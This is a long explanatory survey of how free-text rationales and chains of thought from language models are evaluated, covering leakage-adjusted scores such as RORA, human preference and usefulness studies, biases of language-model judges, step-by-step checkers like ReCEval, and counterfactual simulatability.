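These results give more reason to trust the rankings than the scores themselves. Jiang and colleagues chose the threshold by inspecting a small sample of training data and checking that most rationales had more than a minimal number of flagged words. Another researcher could reasonably choose a different value and get a different score. A sensible precaution is to add known leaks to some rationales, as Jiang and colleagues did, and adjust the settings until those leaks stop affecting the score.

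*RoRa* appeared at a leading computational linguistics conference in August 2024. Almost all the available evidence for the method comes from its developers' own tests on two sets of questions.

### Can leakage be separated from reasoning?

RORA assumes that the leaked answer in a rationale can be discounted without damaging the reasons. This seems doubtful at first, because a good argument often ends by stating its answer. In "Horses regularly carry loads heavier than Chuck Norris, so he could ride a horse," the second half would be a vacuous rationale on its own, because it only states the answer.

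But RORA only withholds credit for an argument's conclusion. It does not penalise the argument for having one. A reader who accepts the claim about heavy loads can work out the rest, so the claim should still raise the evaluator's confidence. The scores for gold and gold plus leak suggest that this works when a rationale consists of a set of facts plus a separate sentence that states the answer.

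The intermediate steps of an argument are harder to classify. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) uses a language model to check whether hints for maths problems leak their answers. The model is instructed to count a hint as leaking if it contains the answer or an equivalent expression, but not if it only describes a method or a partial setup. To multiply 17 by 23, one can add 340 and 51 to get 391. The hint "340 + 51" is both equivalent to the answer and a partial setup. It is a real step in the reasoning, but it leaves the reader only a simple addition to do.

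Masking the answer doesn't help when the remaining text gives it away. In *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025), a language model masks every form of the answer in a maths solution. The mask itself reveals less than it would in a yes/no question, because it doesn't indicate which number is missing. But a reader can still calculate the answer from "340 + 51 = ___".

Yes/no questions create a different problem, since a single word can both give the reason and reveal the answer. If words such as "cannot" are more common in rationales for "no", the small model may flag "can" and "cannot", and T5 may turn "People can ride horses" into "People cannot ride horses". The evaluator would then learn to ignore the difference between these two sentences, even though the answer depends on it.

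The same could happen to words that are not negations. Many StrategyQA questions are about impossible events, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. If "died" often appears in rationales for "no", a simple classifier may flag it as a leak, even though Aristotle's death is the best reason for that answer. RORA's main protection against this is that T5 should restore words it can guess from the context. This may not always be enough, since in the example of Ann and the train station, T5 changed words that were evidence for the prediction rather than a statement of it.

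We can roughly estimate how much RORA removes by comparing its scores with those of the stripped-down version. The score falls only from 0.121 to 0.115 for the human StrategyQA rationales, but by between 35% and 44% for those written by language models. Some of this must be leakage, since GPT-4's rationale about the Great Wall ends with "The answer: yes." But language models also tend to write out reasoning that the human facts leave implicit, and this reasoning is likely to contain words like "cannot" and "therefore not". Jiang and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged words carried real reasons, so it isn't clear how much of the fall comes from removing useful content.

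Other leaks can't be fixed by removing particular words. Someone who already knows the answer may mention only the facts that favour it. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves a related result for explanations that highlight parts of an input. A method that uses the predicted class to build an explanation can make that class look more likely than it is by leaving out the evidence against it. A rationale that mentions people riding horses but not Chuck Norris's (imaginary) broken leg would mislead in the same way. Rewriting the rationale doesn't help, because every version contains the same selected facts.

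Leakage also might not always be harmful. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that models that predict a label from human-understandable concepts can still give useful partial explanations when extra information leaks through with those concepts. It accepts, however, that the usual metrics may not show whether a model uses its concepts as an expert would. The argument doesn't apply directly to free-text rationales, which differ too much from concept-based models. Still, a rationale that gives a good reason and then states the answer is often more helpful to a reader than one that leaves the answer out.

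### Long rationales and open-ended answers

If a long chain of thought gives its answer at the end, an evaluator can also separate reasoning from leakage by scoring only the text before the answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly measures how useful part of one model's reasoning is to another model, then recalculates the result without the cases in which that part already contains the answer.

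Removing the effect of a leaked answer requires a reliable way to find the answer. In the paper's maths data, nearly half of the matches were easy to spot because the answer was in the box that marks the final result. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) looks for the earliest segment that reveals the correct answer. For one set of competition problems, it only checks whether the correct number appears by itself in the text. This could produce false matches, since a solution whose answer is 12 might mention 12 students in its first line. In logic puzzles, where the answer is a whole grid, the paper also tracks which cells the reasoning fills in correctly at each stage. The answer to these puzzles leaks gradually, and each newly filled cell is also a step in the argument.

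The answer's position in a rationale is a less useful guide when the writer knew the answer from the start. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared reasoning that models wrote with and without seeing the correct answer. The answer appeared in the first fifth of the text in 48.7% of the chains written with it and 36.5% of those written without it. A post-hoc rationale always comes after an answer, so cutting it off where the answer first appears could leave little to score.

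RORA has no direct way to use position, and long texts make its rewriting step harder. An answer may appear many times in different forms, and T5 would have to change all of them consistently. Ross and colleagues found that T5's output sometimes broke down when they masked a large share of a text. Length can also make scores harder to compare. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.895 between the average length of a dataset's rationales and the V-information they provide. This correlation comes from only seven datasets, and rationales may also help more on tasks that need longer ones. A difference between the scores of short and long rationales could therefore reflect the task more than the quality of the reasons.

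Open-ended answers are a more basic problem, because RORA needs a list of possible labels. T5 generates one version of the rationale for each label, and the IRM penalty uses the evaluator's probabilities for all of them. This is easy with two labels or five options. A question such as "Why did the bridge collapse?" has no such list, and the correct answer can take many forms. Researchers could invent some wrong answers for T5 to use, but the result would depend on how plausible those answers were.

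Metrics for open-ended answers can do without the list if they don't adjust for leakage. *Chart-RVR* (2025) evaluates reasoning about charts by how much it increases a large model's log probability of the correct answer, given the chart and the question. This calculation is the same as in the stripped-down version of RORA, except that the large model needs no training on the rationales. The paper leaves out two datasets because most of their questions are binary, and it scores only correct responses. A chain of thought that stated the correct answer without reasoning could therefore score close to the maximum.

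## Asking people or language models to judge a rationale

The metrics so far judge a rationale by its resemblance to a human text or its effect on a prediction. A more direct approach is to ask for a judgment. People can rate the rationale, a language model can score it against written criteria, or software can check its steps one at a time. All three can work without a gold rationale, but they differ in what they can assess:

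| Judge | Support for the label | New information | Truth | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Yes | Yes, if asked about it | Only what they know or look up | Yes, for short arguments |
| Language model with a scoring guide | Yes | Yes, if the guide asks | Only what it knows or can look up | Yes, but it makes mistakes |
| Step checker | Partly, through each step's effect on the answer | Yes | Mostly conflicts with the text it has | Yes, within each step |

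### What people prefer

Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, showed crowd workers two explanations of the same correct answer and asked which was better. One came from an existing dataset and the other from GPT-3, which had been given the correct answer and 8 to 24 example explanations. Three workers compared each pair, with 250 pairs per dataset.

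The table gives the percentage of choices for GPT-3, then for the human explanation. The rest were ties.

| Dataset | Examples from the dataset | Examples by the researchers | Researchers' examples plus a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8 / 20.3 | 78.9 / 7.2 | 93.5 / 2.9 |
| ECQA | 34.4 / 52.7 | 45.7 / 44.5 | 70.1 / 19.9 |
| e-SNLI | 24.8 / 63.6 | 40.7 / 49.6 | 43.2 / 49.9 |

For the last column, GPT-3 wrote five explanations per question, and a model trained on workers' judgments picked the one workers were most likely to accept. GPT-3 itself did not change, but better examples and this filter took it from clearly losing to clearly winning on ECQA. A single comparison of this kind is therefore weak evidence of whether a model explains better than people do.

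The workers often disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was between 0.2 and 0.5 without the filter and only 0.05 for the filtered ECQA explanations. Alpha tends to be low when most choices go the same way, so a low value is consistent with the overall preference for GPT-3. But the workers barely agreed on which pairs were the exceptions, so a verdict on any one pair is unreliable.

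Wiegreffe and colleagues also asked workers to rate explanations on separate qualities and to say whether each was acceptable overall. Acceptability had the following Spearman correlations with the other ratings:

| Quality | Correlation with acceptability |
|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.31 |
| Generality | 0.25 |
| Support for the label | 0.22 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.17 |
| Suitable amount of information | 0.16 |
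| New information | 0.05 |

Whether an explanation added new information, which REV and RORA try to measure, had almost no connection with whether people accepted it. On a scale from −1 to 1, ECQA's human-written explanations averaged 0.6 for new information and GPT-3's averaged 0.1. Workers also thought ECQA's explanations supported the answer better, yet they accepted GPT-3's more often. One possible reason is that ECQA's explanations also argue against the wrong options, which workers may have found excessive.

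Much of what made an explanation acceptable could be detected without the question. On CommonsenseQA, all three workers accepted an explanation picked at random from the five 30.6% of the time. They accepted the one picked by a T5 Large filter 49.8% of the time when the filter saw only the explanations, and 55.4% when it also saw the question and answer. Over three-quarters of the filter's improvement on chance therefore came from the explanation's text alone. A larger filter made more use of the question, but still got over half of its improvement from the explanation's text.

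Where the filter selected for approval and replaced GPT-3's default explanation, workers rated the replacements higher for new information and support. On CommonsenseQA, they also rated them lower for factual accuracy.

### Whether people answer better

Instead of asking for opinions, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, tested whether rationales helped people answer questions. Five crowd workers answered each question, read a model's rationale and answered again. The researchers took the majority answer at each stage and sorted the rationales into three groups:

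- Useful: the answer was wrong before and right after.
- Not useful: the answer was wrong after, whatever it had been before.
- Unsure: the answer was right both times.

These are the results for StrategyQA, as percentages of each model's rationales, with the model's own accuracy for comparison:

| Model | Useful | Not useful | Unsure | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 20.3 | 25.8 | 53.9 | 60.0 |
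| T5-3B | 18.1 | 35.2 | 46.7 | 56.7 |
| T5 Large | 15.1 | 44.1 | 40.8 | 67.0 |

Of the three models, T5 Large answered most accurately but wrote the least useful rationales. Across all three, whether a model answered correctly barely predicted whether its rationale was useful. Similarity to the gold rationale, measured by BERTScore, was hardly a better predictor.

Overall, about 18% of the rationales were useful. This figure understates how often they helped when help was needed, because a rationale could only count as useful if people had got the question wrong without it, and they got at least 47% of the questions right without one. With the rationales, people corrected at least a third of their initial mistakes. The exact share is unclear because the "not useful" group combines rationales that misled people with rationales that failed to correct a mistake.

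The test can also overestimate how useful a rationale is. On a yes/no question, anyone who starts with the wrong answer and changes it will be right, even if the change was a guess. A fair estimate would need a comparison group that answered twice without reading a rationale. A rationale that only says "The answer is True" would presumably count as very useful whenever it was correct, because the definition doesn't adjust for leakage.

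Joshi and colleagues partly address this by asking people related questions. For example, the original question might be whether the Moscow Kremlin could fit inside Disneyland, with a rationale saying that the Kremlin covers 68 acres and Disneyland 85. A related question asks whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. The answer changes from "yes" to "no", so a reader who had learned the two areas would get it right, but repeating the original answer would be wrong. Useful rationales improved people's answers to such questions, and rationales from the "not useful" group often made them worse.

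Two small T5 models then replaced the human readers, and only one of them saw the rationale. The resulting score, GEN-U, was a better guide to how useful a rationale was to people than accuracy or BERTScore. Its association with usefulness was 0.227 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.04 for each of the others. Training T5 Large to increase its GEN-U score raised the share of useful rationales from 15.1% to 17.0%, while its accuracy fell by two points.

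*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler automated test to train a model that checks claims against documents. An explanation receives a reward if a weaker model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, gives the correct verdict after reading it. Unlike LAS, this reward does not adjust for claims the weaker model would have got right without the explanation, or for explanations that just state the verdict.

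### Why preference and usefulness come apart

The workers in Wiegreffe and colleagues' study already knew the correct answer, so they could concentrate on how well the explanation read. Those in Joshi and colleagues' study had to work out the answer, so they needed the explanation to give them information.

A persuasive rationale for a wrong answer can earn a high rating for support and still mislead a reader who doesn't know the answer. Ratings also correlated with leakage in Hase and colleagues' study. An explanation's plausibility does not correlate with how precisely it lets people predict a model's answers to related questions.

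A rationale that people prefer or find useful can still be false. One of Joshi and colleagues' questions is whether the gangster Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a Black American cultural movement of the early twentieth century. The rationale dates the movement to the late 1600s and Capone's birth to 1888. The movement's date is wrong by more than two centuries, but it still implies that the works existed in his lifetime, so readers changed their answer to the correct "yes" and the rationale counted as useful.

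The opposite happened with a question about whether the gods Apollo and Baldur share similar interests. In the rationale, Apollo is the god of the sun and the arts, and Baldur is the god of light and peace. These are reasonable descriptions, and the similarity between sun and light is a fair basis for the recorded answer, "yes". But readers answered "no", perhaps because they gave more weight to arts and peace.

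It therefore makes sense to match the test to the rationale's purpose. A preference study suits a product whose users already have the answer and want a readable explanation. If users will rely on the rationale to decide whether an answer is right, they should take a test like Joshi and colleagues', with many questions the model gets wrong.

### Language models as judges

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to rate rationales using a scoring guide. The model can substitute for human raters only if its scores agree with theirs.

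Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, compared human and model ratings while studying whether quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, makes models' explanations worse. They took e-SNLI explanations from Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, each at full precision and in three quantized versions, for 12 combinations in all. Forty-eight native English speakers rated explanations from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness and coherence, with at least two people rating each one. Three judge models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma3-27B, then rated the same sample.

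No judge's scores had a statistically significant correlation with the human ratings. The highest correlations were 0.507 for trustworthiness, from DeepSeek-R1, and 0.498 for coherence, from GPT-OSS-120B.

These correlations compare the average scores of the 12 combinations, not individual explanations. With only 12 points, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant, so the result doesn't rule out fairly good agreement. But the two highest correlations depend heavily on one combination, a quantized 32B model whose explanations people and judges both rated poorly. Without it, the correlations recalculated from the published averages are about −0.25 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.17 for GPT-OSS-120B. The judges' scores apparently separated one clearly bad set of explanations from the rest, but there is little sign that they ranked the others as people did.

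The language model judges also used only a small part of the scale. Average trustworthiness ratings from DeepSeek-R1 ranged from 4.21 to 5.00, and three of the four versions of the largest model got a perfect 5.00. Average ratings from people ranged from 2.55 to 3.51. When a judge gives nearly everything full marks, its ratings can't show small differences in quality.

Adding more model judges would not necessarily help. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B agreed closely with each other on trustworthiness (a correlation of 0.862), but neither agreed reliably with people. Gemma3-27B's scores were unrelated to those of either model. Wang and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that the judges may have relied on surface features such as fluency and length.

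### Length, confidence and the judge's own view

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested for such biases in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, though with summaries rather than rationales. Five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries and explained their verdicts. In most of the experiments, both summaries in a pair were paraphrases by the same model, so neither should have won.

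Padding one summary with redundant text increased its share of the verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the judge. Rewriting a summary in a more confident tone, without changing its facts, had a similar effect.

A scoring guide made this worse. When the judges had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, padding shifted the verdicts by 9 to 14 points, even though conciseness was one of the criteria. Padding had an effect of at most 2 points when the judge first wrote notes with quotations, could not change them afterwards, and then scored the summaries from the notes alone. The guide did have one advantage over an open-ended request. With it, the judges declared a tie between the paraphrases at least 71% of the time, which they almost never did without it.

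Tapwal and colleagues also examined the judges' stated reasons. They labelled the summaries as written by a language model or an older system, sometimes swapping the labels, and looked at cases where the labels did not change the verdict. In these cases, about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations still used language that matched what the label implied. For three of the other judges, 10% or less did. If an explanation changes while the verdict and the texts stay the same, it is poor evidence of what produced the verdict.

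They also report that the explanations changed greatly, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, the two explanations' embeddings would then point in largely opposite directions, which is unlikely for two texts about the same summaries, so the figure may not measure what the formula describes. They give no confidence intervals, and larger judges might behave differently.

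A judge may also favour familiar writing. Tapwal and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues' finding that language-model judges prefer text from their own family of models. With rationales, a judge may also mark down an explanation because they disagree with the answer. People found this hard to avoid in pilot studies by Wiegreffe and colleagues, so the experiments had GPT-3 explain the correct answer.

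An evaluator who wants to score rationales for wrong answers can check whether a language model judge favors rationales it agrees with. The evaluator has the judge answer each question itself, then compares its scores for rationales that agree with its answer and rationales that don't. If people rate the two groups equally but the judge doesn't, the judge's own opinion is probably affecting its scores.

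### Checking one step at a time

An overall score can hide the point at which an argument goes wrong. Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, treat a rationale as an informal proof and score each sentence as a step. Software splits the step into claims and classes one as the conclusion and the rest as premises. ReCEval then applies three tests:

1. Do the premises in the step entail its conclusion? A model trained on tasks like e-SNLI estimates the probability.
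2. Does the conclusion contradict the input or an earlier conclusion? The score is 1 minus the highest probability of contradiction.
3. Does the step make the model's answer easier to predict? This is the conditional V-information calculation that REV uses, with the earlier steps as the baseline.

For step s⁽ⁱ⁾ and the model's answer â, the third score is

gain = log g[s⁽¹⁾, …, s⁽ⁱ⁾](â) − log g′[s⁽¹⁾, …, s⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾](â)

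where g and g′ are the trained evaluators. On each test, the whole rationale gets the score of its worst step.

Suppose a model answers "no" to the question about Chuck Norris and gives the three steps below. The second step contains the false premise that no horse can carry an adult. The scores are invented to show what a competent checker should produce with only the question as input.

| Step | Entailment | No contradiction | Probability of "no" after the step | Gain |
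|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuck Norris is a grown man, so he is an adult. | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0 |
| No horse can carry an adult, and Chuck Norris is an adult, so no horse can carry him. | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| No horse can carry Chuck Norris, so he could not ride a horse. | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The probability of "no" is 0.50 before the rationale begins. The false premise passes every test, because the conclusion follows from it and nothing in the input contradicts the conclusion. The step that states the false premise also has the highest gain. The opening step is true and necessary to the argument, but it has the lowest gain, so the whole rationale scores zero for informativeness.

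If the input also contained the fact "People can ride horses", the contradiction test should catch the error, because the final conclusion conflicts with that fact. But the test checks only conclusions, so it would miss the false premise in "All film actors ride horses, and Chuck Norris is a film actor, so he could ride a horse", whose conclusion agrees with the input.

The entailment test can also be too strict. If the second step left out "and Chuck Norris is an adult", its premises would no longer entail its conclusion, although any reader would remember that fact from the step before. Prasad and colleagues offer a looser version that measures how easily a model can produce the conclusion from the premises. They acknowledge that ReCEval may not suit arguments that depend heavily on unstated knowledge, as most in StrategyQA do.

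### How well step checks find errors

Prasad and colleagues tested ReCEval on EntailmentBank, a set of science questions with multi-step arguments, after using a program to insert errors. They also tested it against people's judgments of model-written solutions to school maths problems. They compared ReCEval with ROSCOE, an earlier collection of step-level metrics, using Somers' D, which is 1 if a score separates faulty arguments from sound ones perfectly and 0 if it does no better than chance.

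| Test | ReCEval | Best ROSCOE score |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted hallucination | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Inserted negation | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Inserted irrelevant sentence | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Step repeated word for word | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination in a maths solution | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Arithmetic error in a maths solution | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Overall quality of a maths solution | 0.36 | 0.28 |

ReCEval usually does better than ROSCOE, but both are much better at finding artificial errors than errors made by models. The figures are somewhat too high because each method has several variants and the table shows the best one for each type of error.

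Scoring a rationale by its worst step may be too harsh. Only 72.7% of EntailmentBank's human-written arguments had a positive gain at every step, meaning that each step made the answer easier to predict. When Prasad and colleagues looked at runs of three steps, 92% of the arguments had positive gains throughout. A fact may become useful only when a later step combines it with another, as with the premise that Chuck Norris is an adult.

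ReCEval can also help choose between answers. FLAN-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, got 17.3% of the maths problems right with a single attempt at each. Generating 20 solutions per problem and choosing the one ReCEval ranked highest raised this to 20.5%.

Researchers can also test a step by removing it. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, did this for rationales about whether claims on social media were true. For each step, they calculated

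Δ = log P(answer | claim, full rationale) − log P(answer | claim, rationale without the step)

In rationales that reached the correct verdict, an average of 42.85% of the steps had a negative Δ, meaning that the verdict was more likely without them. The paper concludes that many correct rationales contain useless or harmful steps. But most values were close to zero, and if a step makes no difference, small fluctuations will make its Δ negative about half the time. So the result is better evidence that many steps are redundant than that they are harmful.

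Redundant steps make this method's results hard to interpret. If two steps give the same reason in different words, removing either one changes little, so both look useless even if the verdict depends on that reason. ReCEval adds steps in order, so it would give credit to the step that came first.

Wang, Miao and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of steps that could support the verdict on its own. Two steps were enough for about 2.8% of the correct rationales, and four or fewer for about 12.9%. Their criterion was very strict because log probabilities are negative, so the formula as printed requires the selected steps to make the verdict slightly more likely than the full rationale did. Under a looser criterion, a few steps would probably have been enough for many more rationales.

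### A valid argument the model did not use

A rationale can pass all of these tests without being the reason for the model's answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave GPT-3 the correct answers to questions it had answered incorrectly, and it explained those answers about as well as the ones it had chosen itself. Its explanations of the correct answers could not have been its reasons for choosing them, because it had chosen different answers.

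A step checker would not detect this, because the conclusion would follow from its premises whichever answer the model had originally given. Even the Δ calculation measures a step's effect on the scoring model. In Wang, Miao and colleagues' experiment, that was a 4-billion-parameter model scoring rationales written by much larger ones. Prasad and colleagues say that whether a chain reflects the model's internal reasoning remains an open question.

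Step checks are more informative when they find a fault. If a rationale contains an invalid step but still reaches the correct answer, as in the triangle example from Barez and colleagues, the written argument can't fully account for the answer. The model must have corrected the mistake without saying so, used another method or guessed. Finding no faults doesn't show whether the model used the argument. To find out, an evaluator has to change something and observe how the model behaves.

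## Predicting the model's answers to changed questions

The easiest thing to change is the question. Suppose a model answers "yes" when somebody asks whether eagles can fly, and gives the reason "all birds can fly". A reader who believes this reason will expect another "yes" for penguins, and an evaluator can find out by asking. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, use this example to introduce counterfactual simulatability, which measures how well a rationale lets people infer the model's answers to related questions. (They are a different group from the one behind REV.)

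Predicting the answer to a new question avoids most label leakage. LAS and RORA have to correct for leakage because they test predictions of the same answer that the rationale supports. With a new question, the rationale can usually reveal only the answer to the old one. For example, "The answer is yes" doesn't help a reader predict the model's answer to a new question about penguins. Some leakage returns if the two questions are very similar, because copying the old answer will then often give the right prediction.

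The evaluator compares the reader's prediction with the model's answer, not with the facts. A model that answers "no" for penguins is right about penguins, but its rationale misrepresented how it handles questions about birds. Chen and colleagues found a similar case with GPT-4. It answered that it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. When the researchers asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, GPT-4 answered "no".

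A crude rule can score well for the same reason. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that refuses a prompt exactly when it contains the word "bomb", and accurately explains this. The explanation is useful even though the policy is poor, because an auditor can work out when the model will refuse too much or too little.

### Scoring ten questions

A language model first reads the rationale and writes some related questions. A simulator then infers the model's answer to each one, or declares that no answer follows. Finally, the evaluator puts the questions to the model. Here is an invented result for "all birds can fly":

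| Follow-up questions | Inferred answer | Model's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? Pigeons? Parrots? Owls? | Yes | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Can penguins fly? Ostriches? | Yes | No | 0 of 2 |
| Can bats fly? Can squirrels swim? Do eagles build nests? Do snakes lay eggs? | None follows | Not needed | Not counted |

Write C* for the set of predictable questions, h(x′) for the simulator's answer to question x′ and o(x′) for the model's. Then

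precision = (number of questions in C* with h(x′) = o(x′)) / |C*|

Six of the ten questions are predictable and four of those predictions are correct, so precision is 4/6, or about 0.67. The other four questions don't affect it. In Chen and colleagues' test on StrategyQA, about 59% of the generated questions were predictable.

Generality measures how varied the predictable questions are:

generality = 1 − the average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs of different questions in C*

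Here α is a measure of similarity. One option is to divide the number of words two questions share by the number of words that occur in either, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can penguins fly?" and "Can owls fly?" share one word out of three, as do all 15 pairs in the example, so generality is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Generality depends heavily on the choice of measure. On StrategyQA, Chen and colleagues got an average generality of 0.66 with this measure and 0.30 with the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings.

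### What the simulator may assume

People don't always agree about what follows from a rationale. One model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this rationale let them predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others disagreed because the rationale didn't give the lifespan of turtles or sharks.

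Chen and colleagues asked annotators whether the rationale, together with the original question and answer, entails an answer to the new question. Annotators had to follow the rationale wherever it applied but could fill gaps with common sense. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" entails that pigs can, because pigs are omnivores. A model that did not know this could answer "no" for pigs without contradicting itself, and its rationale would lose credit unfairly. Chen and colleagues accept this error because checking what the model knows before every question would take too long.

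Even with these rules and a qualifying exam, agreement between people was only moderate. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.504 on StrategyQA and 0.265 on a second task, in which a model picks the better of two replies to a post. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another (0.486 and 0.296), so Chen and colleagues used it as the simulator for the second task and kept people for StrategyQA.

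A simulator can also go wrong by answering the new question itself instead of predicting the model's answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses such predictions to train models, and its simulator instructions include a warning that the model makes mistakes and that assuming it will answer correctly will not work.

### The 2023 results

To check that precision could detect bad rationales, Chen and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and forced it to defend the answer it had rejected. Normal rationales had a precision of 83.4% and forced ones 38.2%. The second figure is worse than chance, presumably because the model still answered related questions using its own knowledge and not the forced rationale. This was a fairly easy test because the forced rationales all defended wrong answers. Many of them must have contained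 false claims, so a score that measured only whether rationales were true would probably have separated the two groups as well.

The main results, as percentages, were:

| Task | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, post-hoc | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Choosing a reply | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

GPT-4's rationales were more precise than GPT-3.5's. Writing the reasoning before the answer made little difference.

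The StrategyQA average of about 80% is hard to interpret because nobody made the same predictions without the rationales. The models answered about 76% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly, so a simulator who ignored the rationales and always predicted that the model would answer correctly might have done nearly as well. This comparison is rough because the follow-up questions may have been easier or harder than the originals.

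Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible the rationales were. They compared four rationales for each question and found almost no correlation between plausibility and precision (Pearson 0.012, Spearman 0.021). They argue that noisy ratings cannot explain this, because different people's ratings correlated at almost 0.4. They conclude that training models to write rationales people approve of may not make the rationales more predictive.

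But the precision scores were also noisy, because each rationale had ten follow-up questions and only 59% of them were predictable, which left about six predictions per score. If the true precision is 80%, a score will typically be off by about 16 percentage points through chance alone. That much noise would hide a weak link between plausibility and precision, and perhaps a moderate one, so the result is good evidence only against a strong link.

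### When the answer is a whole text

Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so the method needs changing for longer outputs. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, split each explanation into small units of information. If a model explains that a summary should include the key event, and the new article is about the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics, a reader can expect the summary to mention the ceremony. A new input counts as predictable if it contains every unit of the explanation:

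precision = (units of the explanation that appear in the new output) / (all units of the explanation)

For medical advice, the units to look for are the patient's details in the input and the suggestions in the output.

People checked GPT-4 Turbo's explanations for both tasks. For news summaries, precision was 0.81 for chains of thought and 0.89 for post-hoc explanations, while for medical advice it was 0.51 and 0.59. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models describe a skill, such as summarising, better than they describe how they apply medical knowledge.

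The difference may be due as much to the set-up. The prompt for news told the model to keep its explanations abstract, and almost any competent news summary will mention the key event, so a reader would expect that even without an explanation. In medicine, annotators found that GPT-4 Turbo had split only 57% of the explanations correctly, compared with 96% for news. Only 52 of the 90 new patient questions it wrote contained every required detail, compared with 74 of 76 articles. When the researchers made the model follow its original explanation, precision rose to 1.00, so the low medical scores don't come entirely from the scoring.

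Medical advice also shows why an honest explanation can fail to predict a model's answer to a new question. Limpijankit and colleagues describe someone who gets chest pain during exercise. A model might suggest warming up properly. If the person adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the sensible advice is to stop taking it. The new question contains every symptom from the old one, so it counts as predictable, but the extra detail changes the answer. An explanation can hardly list everything that would have changed the advice.

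### Predictions with and without the rationale

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) compared simulators' predictions with and without the model's rationale, which the 2023 study had not done. Simulators saw a StrategyQA question, the model's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted the model's answer to the follow-up. They then did the same with the rationale in view.

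Twenty-eight students made these predictions for GPT-4. With the rationales, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth describe this as a modest improvement, but it is only about 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and could easily be chance. The rationales made the students much more confident in their predictions, raising their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

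Some of the students' comments suggest how this happens. Rationales helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question. In other cases, a convincing but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One student read a rationale that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

Language models appeared to benefit far more. Averaged over all conditions, rationales raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1. But these judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the students always had to choose. The effect is visible in the results for GPT-4's chains of thought on follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written:

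| | GPT-3.5 Turbo, without | With | GPT-4.1, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to guess | 57% | 91% | 77% | 92% |
| Correct when guessing | 84% | 88% | 86% | 88% |
| Correct overall | 48% | 81% | 66% | 81% |

Most of the improvement came from the judges guessing more often. If they had flipped a coin whenever they declined to guess, their accuracy would have risen by about 16 and 7 points in this condition, roughly half the reported gains. Being able to predict answers to more questions is still a benefit, and the additional guesses were usually right, but precision doesn't measure that benefit and barely changed.

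The judges were also poor substitutes for the students. On the questions both groups attempted, judges and students made the same yes/no prediction only about 60% of the time.

### Rationales compared with highlighted evidence

Hong and Roth's June 2026 study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compares rationales with feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input influenced an output. Hong and Roth altered parts of a passage, observed the effect, and turned the results into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the most influential sentence.

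They took 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Both questions in a pair concerned the same passage. GPT-5-mini predicted how each of three small models would answer the second question, with and without an explanation of the model's answer to the first. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that matched the model's answer exactly:

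| Explanation | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
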